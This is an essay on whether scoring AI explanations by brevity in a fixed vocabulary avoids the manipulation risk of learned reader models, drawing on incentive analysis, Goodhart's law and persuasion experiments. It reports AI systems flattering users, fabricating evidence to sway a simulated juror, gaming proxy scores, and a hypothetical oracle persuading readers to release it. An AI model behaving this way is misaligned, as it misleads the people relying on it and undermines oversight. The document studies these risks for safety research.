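# Does optimizing against a fixed human-authored vocabulary avoid manipulation risk?

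## What is being compared, and why would a fixed vocabulary seem safer?

A domain-restricted AI works on one technical subject, such as mathematics or engineering, without modelling people. A system with a detailed picture of how people think and judge could use it to fool them, so some AI safety researchers have proposed training powerful systems only on abstract technical problems. In one version, known as STEM AI, developers would also inspect the model's internal computations to check that they stay on science, engineering and mathematics.

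People still have to use the system's outputs, and engineers who cannot follow a circuit design cannot adapt it or check it against needs that nobody wrote into the task. So developers need a way to train the system to produce readable outputs. They can write a list of basic symbols in advance and reward outputs that state their content briefly in those symbols, or they can train a second model to predict how readers will react and reward outputs that get a good predicted reaction. The fixed list looks safer because it seems to give the system nothing to learn about its readers, and so no way to exploit their weaknesses. Whether it is safer depends on what each method rewards and on what happens when a system gets very good at earning the reward.

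### Correct outputs that nobody can follow

Machine-written mathematical proofs already have this reading problem. Several AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Their developers train them by trial and error and reward only correctness, so nothing discourages needless length. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting proofs as correct but "inscrutable". One machine proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long, sixteen times the length of its counterpart in ordinary mathematical prose.

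The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that verified proofs nobody understands now exist. When he wrote, a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so either.

*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a paper on disordered quantum systems, predicts the same trouble in physics, with machine proofs that pass every formal check but that most physicists will still struggle to absorb. It adds that the check shows that a formal theorem follows from formal assumptions, but not whether the theorem says what people meant or why it is true.

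The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* describes another example, from hardware, in which wireless chips designed with deep learning have strange layouts and often run more efficiently than existing ones. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta.

### Two ways to score readability

A primitive set, or fixed vocabulary, is a list of basic symbols, words or operations that people write in advance and leave alone while the system trains. A fixed score is a formula that rates outputs without having learned anything from readers' reactions. The usual choice is length, and the precise version of length is description length: the number of bits it takes to write something down in a given language. If the language has N primitives and all of them cost the same, each symbol takes log₂ N bits, and an output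 of n symbols has

description length = n × log₂ N bits.

Each symbol takes 4 bits in a vocabulary of 16 primitives and 5 bits in a vocabulary of 32. But an output may need fewer symbols in the larger vocabulary, which may have a single symbol for something that takes several in the smaller one. The length of any output therefore depends on the vocabulary somebody chose.

Gu and colleagues used a score of this kind to train a language model to shorten Lean proofs. The reward was the fraction of the original length that the model removed, or zero if Lean rejected the shortened proof. They measured length in Lean tokens, the units into which a program splits the code, and ignored comments and line breaks. A long name counted the same as a short one. The formula did not include any reader's judgment. On one competition problem, their system cut the proof from 1,097 tokens to 76.

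*ImProver 2* (2026), which describes another system for rewriting Lean proofs, makes the standard argument that shorter proofs are often easier to read and maintain. It also acknowledges that length is a proxy and that no reviewers have validated it as a measure of quality.

There is some indirect support in the way people write. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much shorter a proof could get if its writer proved each repeated piece once and then reused it, and how much of that saving the writer had achieved. Human mathematicians had achieved 73% of it in mathlib, Lean's main library, compared with 31% in a large collection of AI-written proofs from OpenAI. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the gap narrows to 86% against 55%. People who write for other people do seem to compress, so brevity and readability go together in ordinary human work,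 but this doesn't show that they stay together once a system pursues brevity for its own sake. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, doubt that they do. They warn that a length score may reward "golfing", which means squeezing a proof into as little code as possible.

The alternative is a learned reader model, which is trained on people's judgments or reactions to predict how a reader will respond to an output. Fu and colleagues came close to building one. They had a language model grade rewritten proofs against a rubric that included human readability, and compared its choices with those of human reviewers on 28 problems. Its choices matched the reviewers' 75% of the time. They used this judge only to evaluate finished work, but a developer could also use its grade as the training reward. The system would then be rewarded for satisfying the judge even when people disagree with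 it.

That last problem is general. Tao quotes the best-known statement of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody selects outputs to score well on it. Both kinds of score are subject to it, including a fixed formula. The argument for a fixed vocabulary depends only on the outputs going wrong in a less dangerous way.

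### Three explanations of one circuit

An example, invented along with its numbers, shows the two directions. An AI has designed an amplifier and has to explain it to engineers in a vocabulary of 16 primitives, such as "resistor", "switch", "in series" and "feed back". It produces three explanations of the design.

| Explanation | Symbols | Description length | Learned reader model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
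| A: a plain account | 12 | 48 bits | 0.70 |
| B: uses one primitive in an odd way | 9 | 36 bits | 0.35 |
| C: adds redundant, reassuring steps | 20 | 80 bits | 0.90 |

One transistor in the design stays half open and works as a resistor, never switching anything. B is shorter because it mislabels this transistor a "switch", which saves the three symbols A uses to describe it correctly. C contains everything in A plus eight more symbols (32 bits) that repeat earlier checks.

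The fixed score ranks B highest and the learned score ranks C highest, so neither selects A, which is probably the one the engineers wanted.

B and C win for different reasons, though. The calculation that favoured B used no information about readers, so the explanation is still 36 bits long if it goes to schoolchildren instead of engineers. C leads only because the people whose reactions trained the reader model responded well to reassurance.

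C is not necessarily a bad explanation, since good textbooks repeat themselves and padding alone is weak evidence of anything sinister. Even in text read mainly by a proof checker, Aryal found that 40% of the OpenAI proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. The worry about C is that its rating of 0.90 measures how readers respond, but not what they have learned. Tao describes the likely result. A human author's proof usually keeps some friction at the hard steps, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which helps readers see where to slow down. An over-polished machine proof makes routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so it is pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

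### Unreadable, misleading, manipulative

An unreadable output scores well, but readers cannot follow it and know they cannot. A misleading output leads readers to accept something false or unsupported, whether or not anything aimed at that effect. Manipulation is influence that works through people's weaknesses and that the system has an incentive to exert.

Published definitions tend to draw the distinctions differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats persuasion and manipulation as one risk, in which an AI shifts people's opinions through dialogue, especially by opaque or unfair means and often against their interests. It tests for this risk by whether opinions moved significantly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model internally represents and what it outputs, where the misrepresentation brings some advantage.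 One of its examples is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which exploits human psychological tendencies while appearing helpful.

An AI scored on length could mislead its readers without meeting either definition, because it holds no dialogue with them and gains nothing from their mistakes. If an engineer reading B finds that the word "switch" makes no sense in context, the engineer stops and asks, and B is merely unreadable. If the engineer instead takes the word at face value and builds a product around a part that is supposed to turn off, B is misleading, and the product fails as badly as if the system had planned the error. The rating of 0.35 suggests that most readers would have some trouble with B, but it doesn't show whether they would be confused or misled.

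C is different because its eight extra symbols raise the predicted reaction from 0.70 to 0.90, so training a system on that score rewards adding them. If the symbols work by lulling engineers into skipping a check, C fits the definition of manipulation, even if every step in it is true.

### The argument from independent audits

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-developed reason to prefer a score that doesn't involve readers. By a human model they mean any part of a system that represents how people think, judge or react, which includes a learned reader model. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they test it on data from fake cities, then on stranger fake cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether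 the developers should then go ahead with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a transit design's appeal to people is good evidence of its quality depends on whether the system used a human model. If it did not, its knowledge was about transit, and a design that looks good to people is decent evidence of a good design. If it did, the design is partly fitted to the people judging it. The developers have to worry about this to the extent that it is easier to come up with a bad design that looks good than with a good one. They want an independent audit, but human judgment stops being independent once the system has optimized against a model of it. The mutual information between outputs and auditors goes up, meaning that you can infer more about one from the other.

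Another example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good. If the system has no information about its judges, perhaps 80% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones look good to them. A design that looks good is then good with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. Now suppose the system selects designs that look good to the judges, so that 95% of good designs and 90% of bad ones do. The probability falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. The judges now approve of nearly every design, and an approved design is barely more likely to be good than one chosen at random.

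Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. A student's score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but skill at passing tests if the student studied past tests. In the second case, the higher the score, the less it reflects knowledge of the material. The human model corresponds to the past tests, and the audit to the exam. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that designers bring back some of the same pressure when they reject flawed outputs and debug the system, though they consider it weaker.

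In mathematics, part of the audit needs no human judgment, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, however polished it is. People still have to do the rest, including judging whether the theorem is the one they wanted. An explanation of a circuit has no such checker unless someone builds one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also make a claim that is easier to attack, that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They reason that bugs may make a first advanced system differ from its intended design, so similar designs ought to be safe too. A commenter on the post replied that this closeness sounded like magical thinking. For example, a police analyst might fit a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can spend their time better. Nobody would reject that project on the grounds that its design is too close to that of a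 system for committing crimes that detectives can't solve.

This objection to the claim about closeness seems right, since Kumar and Garrabrant offer no measure of distance between designs and assert the nearness more than they show it. (Garrabrant later debated with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, whether reducing human modelling is worth the effort.) But the analogy leaves out the search. A detective reads the prediction made by the analyst's model, whereas a reader model used as a training reward is attached to an optimizer that keeps whichever outputs get the highest predicted reaction. If the crime model were used to reward a generator for the crime plans it rates least likely to be solved, the worry would no longer sound silly. The audit argument depends on that kind of selection, so the objection does not refute it.

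### The claim to test

The audit argument supports using a score that carries no information about readers, whether or not the score is fixed. A developer could freeze a learned reader model on the first day, making it as constant as any word list, and C would still win. Engineers could also add a primitive for a newly invented component without adding information about anyone's psychology. A word list isn't automatically free of information about readers, since people wrote it for people to read. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles leak a little information about whoever designed them.

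The case for a fixed vocabulary therefore rests on two claims. The first is that a fixed score gives the system no incentive to exploit readers, because the score rewards brevity and knowledge of human weaknesses would not help the system raise it. The second is that readers notice when a fixed score fails, because over-optimized outputs become unreadable. A fixed score that happened to reward features that fool people would count against the first claim. The second claim is more vulnerable, because it can fail even when the incentives are harmless, for example if an engineer reads a short explanation easily but misunderstands it.

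## Does either kind of score give the system a reason to influence readers?

The claim that a fixed score gives the system no incentive to exploit readers can mean two things. It can mean that the system has nothing to gain by changing real readers, the way a news feed might earn more clicks by making its users angrier. It can also mean that training does not favour outputs whose features happen to influence readers. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because training can favour such features even if their effects on real readers never change the score.

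A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post about AI systems that influence their users, describes a website that suggests five posts in turn. Its system gets a point for every click. A visitor clicks on a cat post with 50% probability and on a panda post with 40%, and leaves if they don't click. But anyone who reads one panda post clicks on every panda post after it. Five cat posts average 0.97 clicks and five panda posts average 2.0, so a system scored on real clicks does best by turning visitors into panda fans.

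Now suppose the score is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the visitor's original tastes. This model gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click, so five of them score only 0.66 and the cat posts score higher. The system no longer gains anything by changing people's tastes. It still picks whatever the original visitor was most likely to click on, even if that is frightening headlines.

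### Following the arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a precise test for whether a system gains by changing something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node represents the system's decision, another represents the score it maximizes, and the rest represent things in the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. The system has an instrumental control incentive (control incentive for short) on a variable X if its influence on X affects its score.

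Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the idea by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to the score, there is a control incentive on X. In symbols, every optimal policy has to satisfy

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision d. Here U is the score, o is what the system observes before deciding, and U(X_d) is the score it would get if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else followed the actual decision.

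Everitt and Carey's group proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Without such a chain there is no control incentive, so you can often skip the calculation. A chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, because influencing X could turn out to be worth nothing.

For an AI that explains circuits to engineers, the three possible scores look like this:

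- Live human ratings: explanation → engineer's mind → rating → score.
- Frozen reader model: explanation → predicted rating → score. Separately, explanation → engineer's mind → whatever the engineer builds.
- Fixed primitive set: explanation → number of symbols → score. Separately, explanation → engineer's mind → whatever the engineer builds.

The path from output to score passes through a real person's mind only when the score comes from live ratings. The other two diagrams have an arrow into the engineer's mind, because engineers read the explanations, but no arrow from there to the score. By this test, the frozen reader model gives the system no more reason to influence readers than the symbol count does. The frozen model contains information about people, but it learned this from past reactions, which the system's new outputs cannot change.

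The control incentive under live ratings isn't always harmful. An engineer who understands the circuit better may give a higher rating, and that path also runs through the engineer's mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. The path test can identify influence that raises the score, but it can't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

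The frozen model must also stay frozen to avoid giving the system a reason to influence readers. If developers keep retraining it on reactions to the latest explanations, each explanation affects engineers, whose reactions change the model and therefore later scores. Everitt and Fox's group describe a related case in a common training design, where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" learns to predict how much reward they will bring. The actor gets its score only from the critic, so the single-decision test finds no control incentive on the outside world. But because the critic keeps learning which actions bring reward, the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world.

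Fixing the vocabulary has some value in itself because it prevents the system from raising its score by influencing real readers, but it doesn't change what the model already contains.

### Cutting the path on purpose

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the diagram into a training method. They start from parts of the world that they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to write down what we want for them and easy to do harm by deliberately pushing on them. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an engineer's trust in a design is plausibly another. Their method leaves the system able to affect the delicate part but stops it from gaining by doing so:

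1. Draw the causal diagram and mark the delicate part.
2. Choose a default for how that part would develop without the system's push. The default can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a forecast, or from simply holding the delicate part at its present value.
3. Work out what each possible action would score if the delicate part followed the default and everything else responded normally.
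4. Train the system on that score instead of the real one.

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river without penalty. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. Under the new score, every action is judged as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path, so it still responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them.

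Farquhar and colleagues point out that a frozen model of a user's preferences is a special case of this method, with the delicate part held at its starting value. A frozen reader model is another special case, since it scores every explanation by how readers would react before the system has influenced them.

But the method is only safe if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. The paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but withstands rough handling. To show what happens without stability, the paper simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Removing the control incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some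 drift.

I would not expect readers to resist influence from a system that searches for outputs a frozen reader model rates highly. The model contains information about what moves people, and the search exploits it whether or not anything is gained when a real person is moved. A search for short outputs is closer to random in its effect on readers. It could still find a persuasive output by luck, or because short statements happen to share some feature that people find convincing.

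*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that scores a system on what users would have done had their opinions not changed. Armstrong and Gorman found a further problem with this design. They imagine a game company that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The new player loses, overrates the mace and buys it. The company tries to remove this trick by scoring the matching system on predictions of what the player would have bought had their original ranking of the weapons not changed.

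But watching a mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. In the system's data, overrating the mace and knowing how to use it always occur together, so a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting purchases from that knowledge alone. Holding the ranking fixed then doesn't stop the system from pushing the mace.

One of the researchers behind the concept agreed in the comments that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from influence, because the system can still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than that, since the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable. The same could happen with explanations. If developers held an engineer's trust constant in the score but still rewarded explanations that draw few follow-up questions, reassuring explanations would still score higher, because trusting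 engineers ask fewer questions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, impact incentive, for a tendency to influence something, whether the influence helps the score or is only a side effect.

### Scores that nobody's reading can change

Another way to keep the system from raising its score by influencing readers is to compute the score only when nobody reads the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead readers to release the oracle from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

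In their counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what really happens and scores the answer for accuracy. At all other times the oracle gets zero and is switched off before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a rule that pays best for an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². An answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already zero.

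Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. For example, a company heading for a profit of 6, with a published prediction of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Once the network was trained, its published predictions raised every company's profit by 30%, even though it had no control incentive, meaning that nothing in its training rewarded it for changing profits.

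A symbol count automatically has the oracle's main safety property, because an explanation's length doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. But it measures only length, whereas the oracle's automated judge checks answers against the truth. If a developer instead used a frozen model of a reader as the judge, nobody would read the answers during scoring, but the highest-scoring answers would still be those predicted to appeal most to that reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke require an automated judge that is not itself vulnerable to manipulation, and an accurate model of a gullible reader would be vulnerable.

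Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, looks more like a fixed vocabulary. It can only choose from a list of answers that people have vetted in advance, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. People read these answers, and the reward may depend on what happens next, so the system can still have a reason to influence readers. The design's safety comes from keeping dangerous answers off the list.

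A primitive set doesn't give the same protection, because a committee can vet every word without vetting the messages those words can form. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and warn that two oracles giving 5 bits each could still produce a dangerous 10-bit message together. A single symbol from the amplifier example's 16 primitives fits within that limit, but the plain account of the circuit takes 48 bits. There are about 281 trillion messages of that length, too many for any committee to read.

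### Which parts of manipulation are left?

Carroll and colleagues find four recurring elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The three scores differ on incentive and intent.

| Element | Live ratings | Frozen reader model | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing real readers can pay | Changing real readers can't pay, but features that work on predicted readers do | Neither pays, unless the features also lower the length |
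| Intent | The system may plan around real readers | The system may plan around predicted readers | The score gives no reason to plan around readers |
| Covertness | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Harm | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" in both senses. Informally, they say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. To measure this, they use the path test from Everitt and Carey's group. The two definitions agree for live ratings but not for a frozen reader model, where reassuring padding increases the reward even though no path to the reward runs through a real engineer. I think the informal definition is the better guide to whether an explanation is manipulative, because the engineer who skips a check is in the same position under either score.

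They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, which rules out accidents. They make no claim about consciousness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a more formal definition, under which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. A system trained on a frozen reader model can therefore intend for the predicted reader to approve, but the score gives it no reason to intend for a real engineer to approve, a distinction that might matter in court.

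Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and it separates manipulation from open persuasion. Carroll and colleagues discuss one measure of harm, which is whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted. Covertness and harm both depend on readers and what happens to them afterwards, so no choice of score directly removes either. The mislabelled "switch" in the amplifier example can still do harm under a symbol count, even if nobody would call it manipulation.

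Carroll and colleagues also argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with an incentive may never find the behaviour that would raise its score, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Imitation is a more likely cause. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and they can reproduce it without being rewarded. Scoring a model on length wouldn't teach it those habits, but would remove them only if they made its output longer. This is a reason to restrict what a technical system learns from, as well as what it is scored on.

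### How much persuasion does selection add?

The path test gives the same yes-or-no answer for a frozen reader model and a symbol count. To see how different the two scores can be, suppose a developer generates n candidate explanations and keeps the one with the highest score. Real training is more complicated, but it applies the same kind of pressure. Let S be the score and P the persuasive effect, meaning how strongly an explanation inclines readers to accept it whether or not they should, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages.

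If S and P are jointly normal with correlation r, then

P = r × S + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. Choosing the candidate with the highest S reveals nothing about its Z, which is still zero on average. The expected persuasive effect of the winner is therefore

r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Candidates (n) | m(n) | Added persuasion if r = 0.6 | Added persuasion if r = 0.05 |
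|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 0.24 |

If the correlation between score and persuasiveness is 0.6, the highest-scoring of a thousand candidate explanations is on average 1.94 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical candidate. Fewer than 3 in 100 unselected explanations reach that level. If the correlation is 0.05, the gain is only 0.16 standard deviations, and about 44 in 100 unselected explanations exceed it. The correlation matters far more than the number of candidates, since selecting from a million at a correlation of 0.05 adds less persuasiveness than selecting from ten at 0.6.

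The formula contains no term for why the score and persuasion are correlated. A reader model has a high r if the reactions it learned from include those of people persuaded by things that shouldn't persuade them. A symbol count might have a low r, or a negative one if terse explanations put readers off. Selecting on a score with a negative r would make the outputs less persuasive than average. A symbol count might also have a higher r than expected, for example if short statements sound confident. A low r protects readers here, but a developer has to establish separately that r is low, even for a fixed score.

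### When the correlation doesn't hold

The calculation assumes that r stays the same however extreme the score becomes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when the measure is optimized, and the assumption is realistic for only some of them.

The regressional form is the mildest. An imperfect measure is partly error, so choosing outputs with high values of the measure also favors high error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, then outputs that measure 4 have an average quality of 2 and an average error of 2. The measure overstates their quality, but choosing by it still helps. The selection formula describes the same effect, with persuasion as part of the error.

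In the causal form, a measure correlates with quality only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned model of people's preferences may come to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Brevity can fail in the same way. Even if people who understand a circuit well tend to describe it briefly, shortening a description doesn't necessarily add understanding.

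In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals works against the measure. The same 2022 paper describes this as a system actively manipulating its proxy, and judged its own models too weak to do so. If the score comes from a reader model, a capable system that searches for errors will find some that are quirks of the model and some that are real human weaknesses the model has copied accurately. If the score comes from a symbol counter, the system can find ways to cheat the count, but the counter contains no information about human weaknesses.

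For a fixed vocabulary, the extremal form is the most worrying. In this form, the relation between measure and goal changes once the measure leaves its usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The first cuts to an explanation remove repetition and probably do no harm. After that, shortening it further may mean leaving out conditions or stretching the meanings of words, and a reader may find the result more convincing because the qualifications are gone.

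A developer could easily miss this. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.05 across ordinary explanations, but that missing qualifications make the shortest 1% one standard deviation more persuasive. The correlation across all explanations rises only to about 0.08, so the formula predicts that choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand explanations will increase persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The true increase is about 1.16 standard deviations, because the highest-scoring explanation almost always comes from the shortest 1%.

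Selection also does less harm when errors are normally distributed than when they have thick tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when a measure equals the goal plus a normal error, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse. A developer who wants to rely on a small r therefore has to measure it among the selected explanations, by testing what readers believe after reading them, and measure it again whenever the search gets stronger.

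## What do systems learn when the score predicts human readers?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of selection on real people and then measured what they believed. In their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with language models that had been instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average rating after the conversation and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

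For some conversations, the researchers added a learned reader model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the generator wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is mild selection by the formula r × m(n), since the best of 12 draws averages only 1.63 standard deviations above the mean.

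Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies by score increased the effect of two open Llama models from Meta by 2.32 points, nearly a third more than the 7.3 points without it. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points on top of 9.8. The researchers suspect that those models produce more uniform replies. The formula also implies a smaller gain when replies are more uniform, because it gives the gain in standard deviations, and a standard deviation is only a few points when the candidates hardly differ.

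The reader model had probably not learned that falsehoods persuade. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was positively correlated with the number of checkable claims, and selection added 1.15 of these per conversation. In the most persuasive set-up the researchers could identify, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. A score can therefore make outputs more misleading without favouring falsehood, if it favours making many factual claims and the generator gets some of them wrong.

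Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no measurable effect on persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.89 points. The drop in accuracy therefore came from selecting on predicted reactions rather than from imitating persuasive text.

### Flattery that rises and falls

Earlier evidence is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the preference model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. A preference model is a learned reader model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer.

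They first studied the human preferences, using 15,000 pairs of answers and 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Agreement with the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimizing against the preference model then reduced sycophancy in some cases and increased it in others. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs. During this training, the model became more likely to repeat the poem mistake and to praise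 a text more when the user claimed to like it. The two procedures started from different models, which may explain part of the difference.

A learned reader model therefore doesn't always reward flattery on balance, because it combines many things that people like, and some of them count against flattery. But this preference model left avoidable flattery, since it picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation.

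More human judgments wouldn't entirely fix this. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, generated 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, its pick still agreed with the user about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Crowd-workers shown a correction and a well-written endorsement of the mistake also chose the correction less often as the misconceptions got harder, so even a perfectly accurate model of those workers would reward some false answers.

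### Simulated jurors and shoppers

Real readers are slow and expensive, so several recent experiments put another language model in their place. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the training score was

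reward = final belief − initial belief.

Only the prosecutors learned, so the juror was a frozen reader model.

The smaller prosecutor shifted the belief of a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In an 1804 murder trial involving a rumoured ghost in Hammersmith, for example, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night in question. The prosecutors also pressured the juror more, with lines like "I urge you to update your belief". Both fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

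Wei and colleagues estimated something close to r for each of 42 persuasive tactics across 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the prompt, the prosecutor and the difficulty of the case. The tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror included misrepresentation, pressure and false information. Logical argument was also associated with success. The reward did not depend on which of these tactics was used, so training could settle on whichever was easiest to find.

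Some of the fabrications were probably honest errors. When the researchers later asked the prosecutors whether their invented claims were true, the prosecutors said some were, and training made them worse at recognizing which claims were false. An honest error still leaves the juror with the same false belief. One weakness of the experiment is that the same Qwen model played the juror and counted the fabrications, and no human juror took part.

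In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated personas, keeping whichever message most of the audience preferred. They also tested one of the trained models on real people. Its sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons with simulated shoppers and 56.2% (520 of 925) with real people. Under this light optimization, the effect on simulated readers was almost the same as the effect on real ones.

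That model's pitches misrepresented the product 2.60% of the time after training, up from 2.28%. That increase is too small to explain a six-point gain in appeal, so the model probably learned mostly ordinary salesmanship. For social media posts, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% for one model and fell for the other.

Knowledge of readers can also improve an argument. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained against a mixture of reader types produced larger changes of belief on new cases than persuaders trained only against readers who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Sample conversations suggest that the gains came from stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully, as a good teacher does.

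### Finding the users who can be fooled

A score based on an average reader can't reward treating individuals differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train a chatbot that had information about each user.

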